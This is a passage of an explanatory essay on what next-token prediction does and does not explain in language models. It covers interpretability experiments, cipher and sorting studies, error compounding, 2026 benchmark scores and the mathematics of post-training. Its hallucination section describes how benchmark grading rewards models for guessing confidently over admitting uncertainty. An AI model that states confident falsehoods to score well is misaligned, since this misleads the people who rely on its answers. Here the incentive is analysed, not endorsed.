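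In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached character 42 with the words "also called". If the text is about the element with atomic number 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters. If the text is about element 13, "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the next token should be a line break. To get both cases right, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, calculate the space left, and compare it with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

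The team found a representation of each of these quantities. The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variation. A linear probe can still predict the count, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, because the curve advances in one direction as it twists, much as height on a spiral staircase shows how many steps someone has climbed. Some attention heads rotate the count curve so that it lines up with the line-width curve when the two values differ by a certain amount. Together, several heads that respond to different gaps give a precise estimate of the space left.

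Two interventions support this account. Deleting the dimensions that hold the count made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with a different one changed whether the model ended the line. The team also found character sequences that disrupt the counting heads, much as optical illusions disrupt human vision.

Predicting a line break is next-token prediction, but the model does it with something much closer to measurement than to a list of words that often end lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a 2026 paper by Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech, looks for the same representation in open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller Pythia 410M. It finds that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

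### A workspace for unspoken words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that a small part of a model's activity holds concepts that the model could put into words and that many other parts of the network can use. They borrow the idea from a theory of the human brain, in which a thought becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace.

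To find these concepts, the team calculated how a small change to an activation $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Combined with the network's output step, this gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. An activation that points in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to write "spider" at some point.

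Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers. When the team replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. With the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 rose to the top in successively later layers of Opus 4.5. A model may therefore carry out each step with heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues described, and still do the steps in the right order.

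The workspace paper also illustrates the difference between reading a network and changing it. The team showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and found the "Spanish" direction about equally often whatever task they gave it. They then replaced that direction with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A probe would have found the same information in both tasks, although only naming the author depended on that representation.

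The model handled line breaks similarly. While it wrapped a text, no character count appeared in the workspace, and changing the numbers there did not affect where the lines ended. When the team asked how long a line was, the count appeared, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest workspace directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. Translation, summaries and sonnets became much worse. But the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, and at most positions in ordinary text its predictions changed much less. These results support the sceptic's view that a lot of next-token prediction needs no flexible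 reasoning. The model can also count characters without the workspace, however, so what remains is more than word frequency.

Most of these experiments used post-trained models, but the team also found a working version of the workspace in a base model. This suggests that predicting text is enough to produce it, without post-training.

The method finds only concepts that have a single token as a name, it doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. In a broader test, the team replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across sixteen kinds of question. Only 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. Swaps between countries worked most often and swaps between numbers least often. Anthropic also invited Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain theory, to comment.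 In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their questions during several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers. The Anthropic team takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict something very well without representing it the way a scientist would. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

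$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits. They simulated many solar systems and trained the network to predict where each planet would be next, which it learned to do extremely accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. A network that already relied on Newtonian mechanics should learn this task easily and predict forces correctly in new systems.

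The network predicted forces poorly. The team used a program that searches for a formula to fit those predictions, and it produced an expression with nested sines that did not resemble Newton's law. Networks trained on different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. When the team applied the same procedure to a comparison model that had access to the true state of each system, the procedure recovered Newton's law.

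This experiment is a serious counterexample to the idea that a good enough predictor must have found the laws behind its data. The training objective doesn't require those laws. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses almost 80 years before Newton explained them with a force, and a network with Kepler's geometry could predict a planet's next position about as well as one with Newton's physics. The network in the experiment may still have had a useful model of orbits.

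Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello. When they trained networks further to reproduce the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed the same next moves as the real one. This need not contradict the earlier Othello experiments, because the two tests measure different things. Li and colleagues changed the board representation and found that the network used it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues tested what the network carries over to a new task after a little extra training, which seems to be mainly the information most relevant to the next move. As with the belief states that Shai and colleagues studied, two boards that allow the same next moves can still differ in what they allow later, and a network can represent that difference but use it poorly on another task.

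### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise a different worry in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared two groups of small networks that draw a picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. The first group came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the images they liked from random variations. The team trained the second group by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

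The two kinds of network produced almost identical images, such as a skull, but they were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single parameter could open and close the skull's mouth. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled", because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces and mixes it with others. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising, being creative and learning new things.

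This would explain how a model can solve one problem and fail at a very similar one, but for language models it is still a hypothesis. Each network in the experiment drew only one picture, so nothing in training rewarded representing the mouth separately from the rest of the skull. A language model has to use the same concept in many sentences, which should make a shared representation more useful.

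The evidence that language models store unified concepts is mixed. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that the core of the computation used mostly the same features in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the question used. The overlap between languages was also greater than in a smaller model. These results are consistent with a unified concept. But the workspace team's swaps failed more often than they worked in the test with sixteen kinds of question. Some of the failures may have occurred because their tool looks only for single tokens, but the model may also store some concepts in pieces.

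### How far one case reaches

"Nothing but word statistics" is a universal claim, so one good counterexample refutes it. The line-break study is a good one because the researchers identified the quantities involved, changed them and got the predicted effect. Broadening "word statistics" to include counting characters would bring back the weak version of the claim, which doesn't exclude reasoning.

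Showing that a model usually works in an orderly way would take much more evidence than a few successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. On the other three quarters, the model's method could be similar but hard to trace, or it could be much messier. The researchers chose to publish successes, which they describe as existence proofs. The rabbit example, for instance, shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but leaves open whether it plans when it writes something else, such as a legal argument.

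Sceptics have good reason to doubt that correct answers come from a general method. The studies of arithmetic and orbits both found systems that do well on familiar problems without using the textbook procedure or law. It is reasonable to expect such systems to fail on some problems that a person who knew the textbook method would solve. Researchers can test this claim about reliability by giving a model problems unlike those in its training data.

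None of the experiments shows that a model understands language in Bender and Koller's sense. The number of characters in a line is a fact about the text itself, and an octopus could count the characters in every telegram without learning what a stick is. The Texas and spider examples are closer to what people mean by understanding, because the model represents these concepts though the prompt doesn't name them, and uses them to reach an answer. If understanding is the ability to use a concept in this way, the swaps are direct evidence that the model has a little of it. On Bender and Koller's view they are not, because the model's concept of a spider still came entirely from text.

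## Which behaviours the prediction objective does explain

The training objective can help predict where a model will go wrong, though it doesn't settle whether the model reasons. A model trained to fit human writing should do better on things people often write, and researchers have confirmed several predictions of this kind. Most of the failures they found come from the objective combined with something else, such as the data or how developers grade answers.

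### Likely and unlikely answers

In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "own" becomes "bja". The same decoding procedure works for any message and any shift. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) nevertheless predicted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do better when the hidden message was likely text and when the shift was common.

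They reasoned from Bayes' rule. If $c$ is the coded message and $t$ a possible decoding, then

$$P(t \mid c) \propto P(c \mid t)\,P(t)$$

The first factor on the right is how well the decoding fits the code, and the second is how common that text is in general. How common the text is matters only if the system applies the cipher imprecisely, because only one text fits when the cipher is applied exactly. GPT-4 wrote "own" when decoding a message that asked whether people were building "a bridge of their owl". To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, if GPT-4's grasp of the cipher favoured "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but "own" was 1,000 times more likely in that position, the combined odds would be 50 to 1 in favour of "own".

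The team used 100 sentences from a news site as likely answers. To make unlikely ones, they replaced some of the words and shuffled the result, producing strings like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" For acronyms, they compared common words with rare ones. In every task in the table, GPT-4's accuracy depended on how likely the answer was, although none of the tasks involves chance.

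| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Forming an acronym from first letters | 76% | 67% |

The task's frequency also affected GPT-4's accuracy. It decoded 82 per cent of messages with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and 50 per cent with a shift of 13, but less than 3 per cent with any other shift. Those three shifts are the most common in web text, partly because Julius Caesar used a shift of 3 and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, since 13 is by far the most common of the three shifts but had the lowest accuracy among them.

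GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80 per cent of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32 per cent of the time. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as the reverse. With numbers, where both directions appear about equally often, GPT-4 scored 82 per cent in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, so sorting backwards isn't hard in itself.

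McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. They asked for answers without written working, and they expected better prompts to raise the scores. Their results also don't follow from the objective alone. A perfect predictor would decode "owl" correctly, because the cipher determines the message. Practice with rot-13 comes from the training text, so a network that learned from the same text by filling in blanks would presumably also do better on rot-13 than on rot-2. The experiments show that a network which has learned a task imperfectly falls back on what is common in its training text. People do this too, for example when they proofread their own writing, but few people who can undo a shift of 3 would fail at a shift of 2.

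A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Most of the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4. But o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely messages to 47 per cent for the least likely.

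The team suspected that some tasks were now too easy to reveal a difference, so they made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". Alphabetical order was again easier for o1 than reverse order. o1 also used far more tokens on rare ciphers and acronyms than on common ones, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. *CipherBank* (2025) tested several models on a wider range of ciphers and found that no model did well on all of them and that names caused many errors in two of the harder ones. Context gives little help in guessing a name, so a model that relies on likely text should make such errors, although *CipherBank* didn't test that explanation directly.

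### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers proved that fitting a model to a body of text tends to produce such confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even if every statement in the text is true.

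Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. A model that has never encountered someone's birthday can do no better than give each of the 365 dates the same probability, for a loss of 5.90 nats. But when a program samples from these probabilities, it picks one date, and the resulting sentence doesn't show the model's uncertainty and will be false 364 times out of 365.

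The general theorem connects writing true statements with recognising them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Mix valid statements half and half with random errors, and classify a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If this classifier is wrong at the rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), then the share of the model's own output that is false satisfies

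$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's statements have a model-assigned probability above that threshold and how often statements in the training text do. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down. So if a well-calibrated model's probabilities don't separate true statements from false ones, and there are many more ways to be wrong than right, it will often write false statements.

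For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the theorem gives a concrete number. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and let $m$ be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \left(\frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{2}{m}\right)$$

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things observed exactly once to estimate how many remained unobserved. If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples, 20 per cent of which appear only once, and there are 364 wrong dates for each person, at least about 18 per cent of the model's answers will be false.

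Kalai and colleagues' theorem on hallucinations is probably the best case for the claim that the objective matters, because it derives a specific failure from the loss. But they stress that their analysis covers any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text, not just next-token prediction, and that word-by-word output is statistically no more significant in a model than in a human speaker. The theorem also doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood, though it would be a terrible predictor of text.

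The definition of a hallucination also needs care. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala treats a statement as a fact only if the source documents could contain it. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something true that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones, but its bound for birthdays applies only to facts without a pattern, and not to sums, which a model can get right without having encountered them.

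Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the fact that it often doesn't. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, and saying so in the question, so that answering pays only if the model's confidence is above $t$. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is nine points, and a model that is 80 per cent sure should expect to lose a point by answering:

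$$0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$$

This part of the paper is an argument about incentives, supported by a count of benchmarks rather than an experiment. If the argument is right, the falsehoods arise from pretraining and persist largely because of the tests developers choose.

### A first step that training hides

A model can also fail at a task after training on a great many correct examples of it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses the task of finding a route on a simple map, where several separate arms lead out from a starting point and the goal is at the end of one of them. Suppose there are two arms, one running 7, 12, 31, 60 and the other 7, 45, 8, 23. The model gets the start (7), the goal (23) and all the links in random order, and has to write "7, 45, 8, 23". The only difficult choice is between 12 and 45, and the easiest way to make it is to trace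 the route back from 23.

During training, the model predicts each number with the correct earlier numbers in its input, a practice known as teacher forcing. Once "7, 45" is in the input, the next number is the other end of the link that starts at 45. The model can predict every later number in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

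After a network has learned the shortcut, only its prediction of the first number still has much loss. Tracing the route back to find that number takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup makes the result useless. If the network could use any of ten operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and only the right one would reliably predict the first number. Partial progress towards that combination doesn't reduce the loss, so gradient descent has no slope to follow towards it.

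The researchers trained a Mamba model and transformers, including the pretrained GPT-2 Large, on 200,000 maps until they got every training example right. On new maps of the same shape, the networks were about as accurate as picking an arm at random, at roughly 50 per cent for two arms and 20 per cent for five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

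Two changes to the training helped. The first, called teacherless training, replaces the correct earlier numbers in the input with a meaningless placeholder, which removes the shortcut. This usually made the task so hard that the networks couldn't fit the training data, but on some of the easier maps they learned to solve new examples. They learned the later steps of the route first, as they would if they were working backward from the goal.

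The second change was to reverse the answer, so that the model had to write "23, 8, 45, 7". Each step then took a single lookup, and even networks with no earlier training solved the task. The reversal didn't change next-token prediction or teacher forcing, so the failure comes from using them on text that puts the hard decision first and omits the working behind it. Malach's theorem assumes text that includes the working, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result doesn't contradict his.

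Later experiments mostly agree. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) finds that next-token training fails on this task but training to predict several tokens at once succeeds. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a standard next-token model again guesses at random. Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, solve the task in some runs and get stuck in others. The supply of data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that some alternative methods do worse with a fixed set of 200,000 maps than in studies that generate new maps for every batch. Transformers can represent a solution, but *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) calls it an open question whether teacher forcing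 can teach them one.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with fiction. If a novel's resolution depends on a backstory that comes after the conflict, the writer has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict. A model might learn to predict the resolution from the earlier chapters without learning to plan. They haven't tested this, and the rhyming experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku give some reason to doubt that it holds for text in general, although Haiku has also been through post-training. Even a vague expectation of the coming rhyme helps to predict the words before it, so a network can learn to plan rhymes gradually, but it can't learn to plan the route that way.

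### Errors that build up

The networks in the route task never learn to choose the right arm, so they fail at the first step. A better-known argument concerns models that have learned to predict well but make occasional mistakes as they write. Its main proponent is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

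$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

If $e$, the chance of an error at each token, is 1 per cent, a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37 per cent of the time and a 200-token answer 13 per cent. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is correct. But as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out, it assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent of one another and that the model can never recover from one. LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

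Recovery makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability $e = 0.01$ at each token, and a model that has gone wrong notices and corrects itself with probability $r = 0.1$. In a long text, the probability of being on track at any given point settles at

$$\frac{r}{e + r} = \frac{0.1}{0.11} \approx 0.91$$

It stays there however long the text gets. The chance that the first 100 tokens contain no mistake is still 37 per cent, but this matters much less if the model can write "wait, that's wrong" and fix the mistake before giving its final answer.

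An outside check can also compensate for a model's mistakes. If a program rejects every wrong answer and the model can try again, ten independent attempts with a 37 per cent chance each will include a correct one 99 per cent of the time. Proof checkers come close to this in formal mathematics, but nobody has an equivalent for legal advice. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that checking and backtracking can correct the occasional errors of a model that predicts well, but can't fix a model that never learned the right predictions.

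In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute a different assumption, that every token is equally likely to be wrong. They cite evidence that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and argue that errors are concentrated in these key tokens. Concentration alone doesn't make long texts more reliable. If ten tokens out of 100 have an error rate of 10 per cent and the rest have none, the average is still 1 per cent, and the whole text is correct 35 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if every token had a 1 per cent error rate. The argument works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, and they describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings that nobody has yet fitted to data.

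In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a long but simple task. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the information they needed and no decisions to make. Nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

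Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the error rate wasn't constant. To find out why, the team edited the conversation history to vary the number of mistakes in it. At turn 100, models did worse the more mistakes the earlier turns contained, and larger models had the same problem. So the errors weren't independent either, and their dependence makes things worse than LeCun's formula suggests. Sinha and colleagues think the prediction objective is responsible. A text with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, so a good predictor of text should predict one.

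Models trained to reason before answering did not. Their earlier mistakes had no such effect on later turns, and they could also do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100, where the limit is the number of steps at which a model still succeeds half the time. With a constant and independent error rate, getting through 2,100 steps half the time would require an error rate of

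$$\frac{\ln 2}{2100} \approx 0.00033$$

or about one mistake in 3,000 steps. Even on LeCun's assumptions, then, a model with a low enough error rate can complete very long tasks, and each further reduction extends them. Halving the error rate doubles the length.

Some of these failures may have nothing to do with the objective. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that mistakes on long, repetitive tasks arise because attention can't pick out the right token precisely enough among many similar ones. A formula based on this idea matched the error rates in several cases, including some where the prompt spelled out the procedure. If that is the cause, a transformer trained on a different objective would make the same mistakes.

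### The record of 2026

Results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strict limit on how long a model's output can be and still be correct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

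FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, on 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the problem sets differ, but corrections alone can't plausibly explain so large a difference.

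ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two results for Astra from the same day. It scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The first figure is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. The gap between the two shows that a score depends on the whole system, including the software around the network.

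If Astra writes one token at a time, as its predecessors did, these results are strong evidence against the claim that such systems are doomed. LeCun could reply that long reasoning and outside software are a redesign, but the redesign he wanted was a system that doesn't generate text token by token. The results are much weaker evidence about the prediction objective, because all these models were also trained with reinforcement learning. They also don't refute the findings about ciphers and birthdays. The FrontierMath score, an average over mathematics problems, doesn't show whether a model does better when the answer is likely text, or how often it invents a date instead of admitting that it doesn't know. To find out what prediction alone can achieve, researchers would have to give the same problems to a base model, whose results would probably depend a lot on how many worked solutions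 its training text contained.

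## What training after the prediction stage changes

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all been through post-training, which the popular argument leaves out when it says that developers trained the system only to predict tokens. How much this matters depends on how post-training affects a model's probabilities, its abilities and its behaviour on subjects that the training didn't cover.

### Piper's base model

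The journalist Kelsey Piper attacked the premise in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), a reply to Harper's article. She ran GPT-2, which has had no post-training, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the sentence with an unnamed, invented president who resigned "under fire" and joined Congress in 1887. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it continued that text too, with a passage about a Mrs. Taylor who buried an old question among some old documents.

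An instruction-tuned chatbot answered the same request with a poem about Rutherford B. Hayes. Piper argues that the internet contains few or no examples of someone asking for a history answer in iambic pentameter and getting one, so the poem isn't just the usual way such a text would continue. A chatbot can also write a deliberately surprising sentence if asked. She concludes that next-token prediction is an ability the model can use, even to choose unlikely words, rather than what the model is.

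One of her readers replied that Harper was right. The reader argued that language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning "shifts the distribution of predictions", and that almost all the information in a model comes from the base model.

GPT-2 is a poor stand-in for a modern base model, and Piper admits that it is a very weak predictor. Its largest version had only 1.5 billion parameters, while the Llama base model that named George W. Bush in Lambert's example has 405 billion. GPT-2's invented president is therefore mostly a sign of a small model's poor knowledge. GPT-2's failure to treat the words as a question is more typical of base models, although a user can often get around this by writing a prompt that an answer would continue, such as a quiz with the first few answers filled in.

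Any training that changes a language model's behaviour shifts its distribution over next tokens, so describing later training as a shift in predictions is not very informative. The same description would fit a network that went from making illegal chess moves to beating grandmasters. The dispute is over whether the model's outputs are still predictions after the shift. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss, so a model that has had only instruction tuning still predicts text, namely the good responses in its new training data. Reinforcement learning is a bigger change because it replaces that loss with a reward.

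### Probabilities that are no longer forecasts

Suppose that 90 per cent of people discussing the hottest planet online write "Mercury" and 10 per cent write "Venus". A good base model gives "Mercury" a probability of 0.9 and "Venus" a probability of 0.1. The correct answer is Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat, so a developer gives "Venus" a reward of 1 and "Mercury" a reward of 0. The developer also penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities.

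Let $p_0(y)$ be the base model's probability for an answer $y$, $p(y)$ the new probability, $r(y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, this time between the new model and the base model. At the maximum, $r(y) - \beta \ln (p(y)/p_0(y))$ must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer, moving a little probability to that answer would improve the total. Solving for $p$ gives

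$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. So the new probability is proportional to the base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

With $\beta = 0.25$, a reward of 1 multiplies the base probability by $e^4$, or about 54.6. "Venus" gets $0.1 \times 54.6 = 5.46$ and "Mercury" gets $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The new probability of "Venus" is therefore

$$\frac{5.46}{5.46 + 0.9} \approx 0.86$$

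With a stronger penalty of $\beta = 1$, it would rise only to 0.23. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would be above 0.999.

The trained model is right about planets more often, but it predicts what people write less accurately. Its average loss on the human answers rises from 0.33 nats to 1.78. It still outputs probabilities, but the 0.86 it gives "Venus" isn't an estimate of the share of people who would write that. The probabilities accurately forecast only the model's own output, which is sampled from them, and this is prediction only in a trivial sense.

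Rewarding whole answers also changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose the base model starts half its answers to a maths problem with "Let" and then usually works through the steps. It starts the other half with "The" and then usually just states a result. The answers that start with "Let" are right 60 per cent of the time, and the others 20 per cent. Under the same reward and penalty, the new probability of each first token is proportional to its base probability times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that follow it. That average is 33.2 for "Let" and 11.7 for "The", so the probability of "Let" rises from 0.5 to 0.74. It rises because answers that start with "Let" are right more often, not because people have started using the word more.

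The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model's probability as the prior, and a defender of the reader's view could point to this. The comparison helps show how much of the base model survives. If the right answer to a problem has a base probability of 0.5, the training above raises it to 0.98, but the same reward raises a base probability of 0.01 only to 0.36. This may be part of the reason o1 still decoded likely messages better than unlikely ones after its reinforcement learning. But Bayes' rule improves a forecast by using evidence about the thing being forecast, and a reward for saying "Venus" is not evidence that the next person will write it.

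The formula describes an ideal result, which real training may not reach, and some developers leave the penalty out. In principle, the base model doesn't set a hard limit on the result, since softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. With $\beta = 0.05$, an answer with a base probability of one in a million would end up with a probability of 0.998. In practice, the model has to produce that answer before the training program can reward it, which would take a million attempts on average.

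### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. To find out, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, used a measure called pass@k. The model gets $k$ attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. If $p$ is the chance of success on a single attempt, then

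$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Researchers compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics. For code and images, they usually started from instruction-tuned models instead. The reinforcement-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 per cent at 128 attempts.

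Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10 per cent of attempts and problem B on 5 per cent. After training, it solves A on 90 per cent and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 7.5 to 45 per cent. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will almost certainly solve only A.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand. They looked at 25 of the hardest problems that the base model had solved in one set of school mathematics questions, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the team checked this on only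 two problems.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model beat the base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed. They concluded that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use the base model's existing ones more often.

By contrast, *ProRL* (2025), from a team at NVIDIA, reported that much longer reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks let a model solve problems that its base model had failed at every attempt. But *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared results on individual problems before and after training and found that, across the models it tested, more problems went from solved to unsolved than the reverse.

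Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, explain why ordinary training gets stuck. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the program compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

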